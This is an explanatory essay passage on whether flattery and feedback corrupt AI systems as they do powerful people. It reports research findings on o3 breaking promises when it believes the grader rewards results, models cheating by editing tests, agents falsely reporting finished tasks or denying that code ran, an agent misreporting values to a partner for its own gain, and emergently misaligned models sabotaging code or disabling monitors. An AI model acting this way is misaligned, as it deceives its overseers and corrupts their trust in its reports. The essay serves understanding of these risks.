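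In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what an AI system believed its grader liked and looked at whether its behaviour changed to match. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's work, for example by running tests on its code. The researchers studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training.

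The researchers trained each copy of the model a little further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. Just telling the model about the preference would have been a poor test, because it might have treated the statement as false or as a trick. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

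A model that reads that graders like one style of code and starts to use it may have inferred that users like that style too. The documents therefore gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked double quotation marks in code while the leadership liked single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so a model that consistently writes what the grader likes is probably responding to the grader.

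Across four stages of training, o3 sided more and more with the grader on average over 14 sets of coding tasks, though the trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, so training had not just made it more obedient to authority in general.

The researchers then repeated the experiment to test honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round.

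| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted results did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader wanted honesty caused the large change. A test on falsifying official reports showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

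In one transcript, the late model wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it can't show how common such reasoning is. But it is about as close as an AI system could come to the company head who continues a project despite knowing it is bad.

Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on two models whose training history they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. In one, the influence of the grader's supposed taste on coding style rose to 86 percentage points, from 33 in the original model. In the other, which Redwood thought had absorbed the training less deeply, it rose from 2 to 15.

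The finding that reward-seeking grows during training rests on one run of one model. For a training course project, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 4 December 2026). This could mean that Olmo 3 doesn't seek reward, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents hadn't worked. For now, it is reasonable to think that training can produce a model that follows its grader, but not that it always will.

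### Does the model want the reward?

This should be surprising, according to an older argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming what the system wants. A reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded act. If a system is rewarded for getting pizza, and a disposition to get pizza led it to do so, the reward strengthens that disposition. The update does not add a desire for the reward itself, just as Aide B's applause need not make the company head crave applause.

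Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward. His argument covers methods that adjust a policy directly from its scores, like the update rule above, but not systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions. Others think the exceptions outnumber the cases his argument covers. The online forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

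Much of the misbehaviour called reward hacking fits Turner's picture quite well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on the test questions or play down problems in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. A model could do all these things from habit, because they worked before, without representing its reward at all.

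The o3 results are harder to explain as just a habit of finishing tasks. If the late model had only that habit, new beliefs about the grader should not have cut its promise-breaking from about nine times in ten to one in eleven. Some of what training had strengthened must have depended on those beliefs.

Turner's own reasoning can explain how this happens. Reward only strengthens what came before it, but that can include thoughts about reward. A language model often writes out its thinking before it answers, and training reinforces the thinking along with the answer. Pretraining text contains many discussions of tests, graders and rewards, so a model may sometimes write "what will the grader check?" before any reinforcement learning. If answers that follow this thought score well, training makes the thought more common.

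The experiments don't show that o3 was a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because neither test made it choose between the task and the reward. Its code could work with either kind of quotation mark, and breaking the promise both finished the task and satisfied the grader. In one transcript that comes closer, the user asked for an odd number, stray data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. But the researchers chose that example for effect too.

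They also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motives that could do equally well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Turner was right that training a model on reward doesn't automatically make it want reward. That is less reassuring than it sounded in 2022, because a model's honesty can depend on what it thinks its grader rewards even if reward isn't what it wants most.

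The difference matters most when repairing the damage. In the formula, a bad habit is reversible. If raters raise the probability of the pleasing wrong answer from 10 to 94 per cent, and better raters then score it 0.5 lower with the same β, the probability returns to 10 per cent. A model that follows its grader would also improve under better raters, perhaps faster, but it might only have learned what the new raters like. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a tester who saw only those results would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

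## False information in an AI system's context, memory and later training

Once developers freeze a model's weights and release it, praise can no longer change the weights, but false reports can still mislead the model. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages. One agent may manage several others and depend on their reports, as the company head depends on her aides.

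Suppose an AI manager takes over her failing project. It correctly estimates a 4 per cent chance of a breakthrough, and continuing makes sense only above 10 per cent. It asks a subordinate agent to run a trial that is five times as likely to succeed if a breakthrough is coming as if it isn't. The trial crashes, but the subordinate reports that it worked. If the manager trusts the report, it should raise its estimate to 17 per cent, so it pays $10 million for another quarter.

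Real agents file reports like this. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran code planted in their workspace in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem. Three of those denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested a group of live agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. These agents may not have been trying to please anyone, but a false report still misleads the manager.

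### One false report in four places

The subordinate's "that worked" can end up in four places, and it is harder to remove from some than from others.

| Place | How long the error lasts | What else it reaches | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Until the session ends | Nothing, unless the agent passes it on | Correct it, or start a new session |
| Stored memory | Until someone changes the note | Copies that load the same notes | Replace the note with checked information |
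| Shared files | Until someone corrects every version | Other agents, other models and people | Find and correct each version |
| Data for later training | As long as the new model is in use, and perhaps in its successors | Every copy of the new model | Filter the data and retrain, or restore an older model |

The report first enters the manager's context, where someone can correct it by adding the crash log. That should usually be enough, but not always. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues in which agents given impossible tasks invented outside problems, even system crashes. Giving them accurate information during the same session did not stop them.

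A long job won't fit in one context, so agents keep notes. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small office shop, gave Claude a notes tool because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context. Before condensing a long conversation, the software Shapira's team used prompts the agent to save important information. If the AI manager saves "trial succeeded" at that point, the mistake remains in its notes after the session ends.

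In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage one false note can do. They gave an agent running on GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, 150 programming tasks and notes from earlier work, then changed or deleted a single note and kept everything else the same.

| The one note | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| False | 38.7% | 42.7% |
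| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Deleting the false note prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to improve the agent's work, because the agent still needed the information the note should have contained. The researchers chose notes directly relevant to the task, so a typical false note would probably do less harm. On a similar set of tasks with false notes, they told the agent to inspect its surroundings and update what it knew. It did so in 105 of 150 tasks, but only 42 per cent of the outcomes were correct and safe.

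Next, the AI manager copies the result into a project file. Agents running on different models can then read it and repeat it in their own files. If the manager later finds the success reported in three files and counts them as three separate trials, its estimate should rise to 84 per cent, even though all three reports come from one crash.

A language model can also make an error harder to recognise when passing it on. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 failures in a personal assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a bug saved an error page where a later job expected news. The language model turned the error page into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a website for sharing AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. The 22 failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People reading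 the output caught about 70 per cent of them, and the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. Wu studied only one system and could count only the failures that someone eventually found.

Finally, the developer may collect records of finished work to train the next model. If the manager's run is labeled a success, the new model could learn that trials like this one work. It could also learn that reporting success after a crash earns approval. The false report would then be a reinforcement problem, which correcting the original file would not fix.

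OpenAI had a harmless fault of this kind after it trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality wrote 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to GPT-5.5's context in its coding tool to reduce the mentions of goblins. A bad reward caused this fault, but a false report could get into the next model in the same way if nobody caught it in time.

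### When agents agree with one another

A manager might hope that other agents would expose a false report. Experiments on debate suggest that they often give way instead.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had two or three models debate questions with known answers. They looked at debates in which the models disagreed at the start and at least one was right. When copies of the model Llama 3.3 debated common-sense questions, two copies failed to agree on the right answer in 86 per cent of these cases, and three copies failed in 49 per cent. When a separate model judged the two-copy debate, it chose wrongly 41 per cent of the time. The figures for debates without a judge include some that ended without agreement, so they overstate how often the models gave way. Debate also helped in some settings. Three copies of another model, Qwen3, got 72 per cent of a set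 of harder questions right, compared with 66 per cent for one copy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of seeing other agents' answers from the effect of having a second try. They gave difficult maths and science questions to teams of ten copies of the same small model. Each copy then revised its answer, either alone or in a debate where it saw the other nine copies' answers and reasoning. Copies in debate adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, about 32 per cent of the questions ended with the team voting for a wrong answer although at least one copy had found the right one. Copies working alone were at least as accurate, and the debates used two to three times as much text. The models were small and had no assigned roles, so larger models with distinct roles might do better.

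Adding a manager doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the manager may defer to its subordinates. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had ten agents assess a false news story. Seven searched popular outlets, where the story was widespread, and three checked specialist sources. A summary agent then gave the final verdict, and in six of ten runs it judged the story true. In another test, seven of ten agents backed the wrong repair for a faulty phone. The moderator's instructions favoured the right repair, but the moderator switched to the wrong one in all four runs.

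In one test, a chain of five agents planned a patient's treatment. The second agent proposed the correct plan, and the third, instructed to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the researchers told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs, even though they also warned those agents that authorities can be wrong. These are small, staged tests, but a change from no wrong plans to ten out of ten is unlikely to be chance.

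A misleading label can have a similar effect. In one run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a list of agents wrongly placed one subordinate in the manager's own model family. The manager had this agent inspect and install software, and relied on its assurances that the software was safe. The evidence contradicted those assurances, and the manager asked no independent agent to check.

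These managers' subordinates were not trying to please them. Another test by Huang and colleagues comes closer to the case of Prendergast's worker, whose pay depended on what he reported. Two agents explored a map, and only one could see what each square was worth. That agent was told to maximise the team's score first and its own second. It misreported 72 of 128 values to its partner, often reporting the best squares as worth less than they were and then taking them for itself.

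### An AI chief executive

In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper named Claudius ran a real business and lost money, partly by giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs therefore added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers as it refused, and it refused over a hundred. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from the sale.

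The two agents also praised each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. The shop consisted of a few fridges and vending machines, but in one exchange Cash announced the "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" of $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", and Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement".

The business did start to make money, though Anthropic suspects this was in spite of the chief executive, Cash. Anthropic had also moved Claudius to newer models and given it better tools, so nobody can say how much difference Cash made. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, which gave it evidence that did not come from a customer or from Cash.

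Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many weaknesses. The company suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Cash already tended to be lenient when it started the job, and didn't pick up the habit from Claudius's flattery.

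One episode resembles the truth test, because the problem was missing information and the truth was enough to fix it. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and began working out terms. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

### What fixed weights prevent

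Cash praised Claudius overnight, but the praise could not change the model's weights. A new session without notes from that night would start exactly as the previous day's had. Fixed weights therefore prevent new reinforcement from building up inside the model, but they also preserve any faults from earlier training, and false beliefs can still come from the context.

An agent with fixed weights can still learn from its own notes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with three models in simulated housework, online shopping and science tasks. The agents practiced for ten rounds, saving material from each, and then tried new tasks. Some saved records of what they had done, some general lessons drawn from those records, and some both. A fourth group saved only the records, wrote lessons when a task called for them and then discarded them.

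| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

Memory helped on average, so the paper's title is too pessimistic, but some agents got worse with practice. When the Llama 4 Scout model kept both records and lessons, its success rate fell in later rounds, most clearly on the science tasks, where it finished at 7.2 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for the same model with no memory of earlier tasks.

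Wang and colleagues suggest that bad lessons can return after someone deletes them. Suppose the AI manager concludes from the false report that it needn't check this subordinate's trials. It acts on that lesson for a month before an engineer deletes the lesson. That month's records still mark many unchecked trials as successes, so the manager can draw the same lesson from them again. The researchers found that flawed lessons tended to follow earlier flawed ones, which fits this account but doesn't prove it. Stored mistakes do harm even when the system draws no lessons from them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent that saved its own imperfect runs performed worse than one whose saved runs had been replaced with correct ones.

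Reinforcement can also happen without changing a model's weights. The most successful agents in Wang's experiment logged how well each way of using their records had worked on similar tasks, and favoured the ones with higher scores. The company head's score for continuing the project worked in much the same way, although it was a habit rather than an entry in a file. The agents' scores depended mainly on whether the task succeeded. If they depended on users' approval instead, an agent could learn to please its users in the same way.

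A system that updates its weights from user feedback while in use would lose the protection altogether and could learn bad habits quickly. A thousand copies of an AI manager, each making one decision a day, would receive the company head's ten rounds of applause in about a quarter of an hour, and all of that feedback could update the same weights. OpenAI could test its flattering GPT-4o update before release and withdraw it afterwards. If the model were updated continuously, the version in use would differ slightly from the version tested.

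### Fresh copies, replays and restored versions

The operators of an AI system can start a copy with no history, give it the log from the crashed trial and ask it whether to continue the project. A human leader can't set aside years of flattery to look at a decision afresh in this way.

Fresh copies of an AI agent can take over its work well. In the simulated world of *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), researchers shut agents down mid-task and restarted them ten game-minutes later as new sessions, which carried on from shared records. A separate system controlled those records and refused hundreds of invalid actions that agents attempted.

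But a fresh copy still depends on the records it loads. Peng and colleagues ran sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and workspace after each one but keeping the notes. The agent got about 1 per cent of the later tasks right with a false note, 92 per cent with a correct one, and none without notes. A fresh copy also has the same weights, so a second Seymour Cash would probably have approved the refunds too. The debate experiments suggest that operators who use several fresh copies should collect each copy's answer before it sees the others'.

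Operators can also replay a decision to see whether a note affected it. Peng's system, StateWise, has the agent plan the same action again with one note changed or removed and everything else the same. If the plan changes, the system checks the note against the current state of the computer or with the developer, then saves the corrected note for later tasks. With StateWise, agents that started with a false note reached correct and safe outcomes in 93 per cent of the 150 tasks. However, the developers' answers were simulated, and each task had only one faulty note.

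Replays make the truth test much cleaner for an AI system than for a person. Nobody could rerun the Lushan meeting with honest harvest figures and the same Mao. But removing one file at a time can miss an error that has spread. If the AI manager has counted the false success three times, removing one file lowers its estimate from 84 to 51 per cent, and removing two lowers it to 17 per cent. It would continue the project in either case, so testing the files one by one would make each look harmless. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so operators need to repeat each replay several times before trusting the result.

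The last option is to restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Claudius was already too eager to please in the first phase of Project Vend, when it ran on an older model, so restoring that model would not have helped. Restoring the weights also leaves the agent's notes and shared files unchanged. *Always-On Agents* points out that the part of a system that can be rolled back is usually not the part that holds the memory. A restored model could therefore still load a false report saved before the rollback.

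## Whether an AI system without an ego has a self-image that praise can change

Suppose Aide C flatters the AI manager that has taken over the failing project. As before, he reports the true figures and adds only praise for its rare judgement. The AI's weights stay fixed, so his praise can't train it. Many people would expect the praise to have no effect, because a machine has no vanity.

### The no-ego argument

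The case for ignoring Aide C has four steps:

1. Vanity requires an ego, a motive to think well of oneself.
2. People have an ego because evolution gave them one.
3. Training does not give an AI system an ego.
4. Therefore the self-image channel is closed to AI systems.

The first step is true more or less by definition. The second is plausible. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it made them better at deceiving others. But upbringing may matter too, as it seemed to for the Dutch children whose parents overvalued them. If people partly learn to think well of themselves, evolution isn't the only possible source of an ego.

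The third step, in which praise changes the learner's self-image, is less certain for AI systems. No developer tries to give a model an ego, and a model can predict text or earn approval without one. But models learn to continue text written by people who admire and defend themselves, and reinforcement can strengthen any disposition that earns reward. A model that grades its own answers, as in Zhong's toy experiment, gets more reward by grading generously. Training could therefore produce something that works like an ego, though only experiments can show whether it has.

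Flattery can corrupt a learner through its self-image even if the learner has no ego, because only its view of itself has to change. An AI manager could come to overrate its judgement if it has a model of itself that praise can change and that affects its decisions.

An AI system doesn't need to be conscious for an inflated self-image to affect its decisions. A chess program that stores too high a rating for itself might turn down a draw it should accept, whether or not it feels pride.

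### Models that describe themselves

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without ever naming it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models that had learned to make risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on insecure code could state that the code it wrote was insecure. The models had evidently learned something about themselves that no training example stated.

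Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' ratings of themselves reflect this misalignment. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, then retrained them on the right answers. After the first training, the models averaged 0.71 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. After the retraining, their harmfulness fell to 0.43 and their self-rating fell further, to 0.14.

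The models' self-assessments improved more than their behavior did, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. Nobody had flattered the models, and the result doesn't require them to have an ego.

A model's self-description may be just another output that doesn't influence the others. A model that has learned to give bad answers might call itself harmful only because that is another bad answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. Training can teach a model to predict its own behaviour, but it can also change that behaviour. After such training, one version of the Llama model partly described how it had behaved before.

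### When a self-model changes conduct

Better evidence comes from changing a model's character and watching what it does. *Persona vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced a way to do this inside the network. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers record the network's internal activity while it shows a trait and while it doesn't. The difference between the two averages is a vector, v, for that trait. They can then change the activity h as the model works, to

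h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without any retraining.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a similar direction for the default helpful character that developers give their models. A model can drift away from that character in some ordinary conversations, so fixed weights don't guarantee a fixed character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a model can be trained to play a character fluently with little change in what it internally treats as true. Models with emergent misalignment showed much broader changes in what they treated as true.

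A belief about oneself can also change behavior. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. One version of each model learned the reactions of someone who believes they are incapable, and another those of someone who believes they are capable. Hardly any of the reactions mentioned the belief.

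The researchers then asked three of the models factual questions. Even where both versions could answer a question, the "incapable" one was much more likely to pick "I don't know", by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.6. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. They had the same knowledge but used it differently, like the company head after Aide C's praise. The incapable versions were also more likely to stop after being told an answer was wrong.

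Putting the belief in the prompt, without retraining, reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. This suggests that Aide C, who can change only the context, might also be able to change how a model behaves. But a prompt that tells a model who it is works as an instruction, whereas the model may disregard praise as someone else's opinion.

The study compared "capable" with "incapable", so it doesn't show whether "capable" made models overconfident or "incapable" made them timid. The models' judgements of other people changed about as much as their judgements of themselves, so they may have learned that people in general are capable or incapable. The models showed no sign of entitlement. Those with positive beliefs about themselves were more willing to accept an unfavourable division, which the researchers had not predicted.

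Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, interfered with a self-model more directly. They showed a model two summaries of a news article, one its own and one by Claude, and trained it to pick its own. They trained other copies on the same kind of pairs, but with a random summary marked as the right answer. They combined this with training on data known to cause emergent misalignment, such as bad medical advice. In the two models where they could measure the result, training on random answers made the misconduct worse, whether it came before or after the harmful training.

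Training a model to recognise its own summaries usually protected it from later damage, and did so more consistently than training it on general knowledge or correct financial advice. But once a model was damaged, training on those other subjects repaired it about as well or better. Training on random answers might also harm a model, whatever the question. A cleaner test would randomise the answers to a question unrelated to identity and check whether misconduct still increased.

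### The same cheating, described two ways

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) studied a similar effect in more realistic training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat because cheating earned the reward.

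The model also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Researchers tested, among other things, whether it would try to disable a system monitoring it, or frame a human colleague to gain more control over a company's resources. Further safety training on chat-like questions stopped the misconduct in chat. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

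The researchers then repeated the original training, changing only the instructions, which now said that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misconduct was 75 to 90 per cent lower, even in tests that did not include this permission. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

This looks like a self-image effect. Training rewarded the same kind of cheating on the same tasks in both runs, but the cheating implied different things about the model doing it. A locksmith who picks a lock at the owner's request has no reason to think of herself as a burglar. But a model that cheats against its developers' wishes may learn that it is the kind of system that deceives people, and then act that way elsewhere.

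The same study also trained the model on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that this eliminated the wider misconduct, so the meaning of the act evidently mattered, not just the reward it earned.

But permission could work without changing any self-image. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that if an instruction already brings out a behaviour, training has less to change. In their simplest demonstration, which doesn't involve good or bad character, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training instructions said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so the model didn't adopt it as a general habit.

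To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose a model cheats 1 per cent of the time without permission and 90 per cent with it, and training raises both rates to 99 per cent. A convenient measure of the change is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of cheating.

| Instructions during training | Cheating before | Cheating after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 1% | 99% | 9.2 |
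| Permission to cheat | 90% | 99% | 2.4 |

If misconduct elsewhere grows in proportion to this change, permission reduces it by 74 per cent. I chose the starting rates for illustration, so the resemblance to Anthropic's figure means little.

It does show that an effect of this size doesn't require a self-image. A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that once an instruction brings out as much of a behaviour as the reward favours, training no longer rewards increasing it.

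Tan and colleagues also found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment when it was present only during training. If models believed what people told them about themselves, the instruction should have made them worse. Both explanations can account for the result, since the instruction may leave training with less to change, or it may let the model attribute the bad behaviour to a role.

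Later experiments make a single, stable self-image look less likely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this kept the model from taking on Hitler's identity when it was tested without an instruction. But the model often took on that identity when the test instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that the boundary a model learns depends more on the particular words than on their meaning. A model that had concluded "I did that only because they asked me to" should not adopt a character when told not to.

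The models in these experiments mostly learned by imitating fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Both differences seem to help. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction made GPT-4.1 misbehave 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own. The self-image explanation of Anthropic's result is therefore still plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

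Even if it is right, permission is different from praise. In Anthropic's study, the model behaved better when its training was compatible with a good opinion of its own character. But Aide C inflates the manager's opinion of its own judgement, which is more dangerous because it gives the manager a reason to discount the figures.

### Stubborn but easily shaken

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that language models stick to their own answers, as a vain person does, but don't dismiss criticism as a vain person would.

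Researchers asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. They couldn't hide a first answer from people, who remember what they said.

The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 33 per cent when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. The model was not just copying the answer it was shown, because on an easy task where the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one, it usually corrected the mistake.

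When the researchers then told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, the effect disappeared. In this ownership test, the bias behaved as a self-image effect should, with the model treating an answer differently because it was its own.

Gemma's reaction to advice was less like vanity. Suppose a model is 75 per cent sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes's rule, its confidence should fall to 56 per cent. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement changed its confidence by about 2.6 times the correct amount on average, which in this example would lower it to 27 per cent. Agreement changed it by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. If the same adviser agreed, the model's confidence should rise from 75 to 88 per cent, and Gemma's would rise to about 89.

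People in some experiments give slightly more weight to good news about themselves, but Gemma had a strong bias in the opposite direction. Kumaran and colleagues suggest separate explanations for this bias and for the model's stubbornness, and neither requires an ego. Training on human approval may have made models too deferential. The stubbornness may arise because the model treats its earlier answer as a sign of the evidence that produced it, and so counts the same evidence twice.

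So a yes-man's agreement may do little to distort an AI manager's confidence directly. But a manager that can see its own earlier decision to continue the project may become too sure of that decision without any flattery. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck with their earlier answers when they could see them. The experiments used short factual questions, though, and newer models may respond differently.

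### Praise during a conversation

Few researchers have directly tested whether praising a model makes it more confident or more willing to take risks. More attention has gone to how models praise users. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for example, found that models often describe users' ordinary contributions as unusually insightful. Models that do this to people may also do it to other agents, as Claudius did to Seymour Cash.

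Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, came close to a direct test. To the instructions for a range of tasks, they added encouragement (such as "Your correct answer is much appreciated!"), a challenge, or criticism (such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes."). Encouragement raised ChatGPT's rating of its own ability to do the tasks, and criticism lowered it.

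Accuracy did not follow the same pattern. The table gives averages over nine difficult tasks.

| Model | No added remark | Encouragement | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.6% |

Criticism lowered ChatGPT's rating of its own ability but slightly improved its results, so the self-rating probably wasn't driving its performance. All three models are now old. The experiment measured accuracy, which can improve without a model becoming more reckless.

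Other studies measured risk-taking but not the effect of praise. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled very differently depending on the economic identity the researchers gave it, though its own account of its choices was unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that some models bet more aggressively with money they had won. These models seem to have treated their winnings as separate from their original stake, which has nothing to do with self-image, whereas winning might make a person feel skilful.

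Praise can also work as an instruction. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes earlier research in which praising caution or confident brevity changed how often models hedged and how often they were confidently wrong. A model could respond to such praise by giving users what they seem to want, without changing its view of itself.

Researchers could easily test Aide C on an AI manager. They could give many fresh copies the same 4 per cent estimate and 10 per cent threshold, praise the judgement of some copies, praise a different model's judgement in front of the others, and count how many in each group continued the project. If praise worked through self-image, the copies praised for their own judgement should continue more often, but not when someone else was going to run the project. The person giving the praise should also say that he would prefer to cancel, so that a copy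 trying to please him would cancel.

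## Whether the comparison supports the worry that power would change an AI system

Even if Aide C's praise had no effect on an AI manager, people might still expect power to corrupt it, because they have seen power corrupt people. The argument is an analogy. Flattery makes powerful people behave worse. An AI system that ran companies or advised governments would also get deferential feedback, because people would depend on it. AI systems learn from feedback, so a powerful one would come to behave worse, as a flattered king does.

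### How well the premises carry over

The claim that flattery makes powerful people worse combines three claims, about false information, reinforcement and self-image, which don't apply equally well to machines. False information can mislead anything that acts on reports, so that claim carries over easily. The evidence for reinforcement is much stronger in AI training than in adults, so the training experiments are a better reason to worry about it than the example of flattered kings. There is decent evidence for the self-image effect in people but very little in AI systems.

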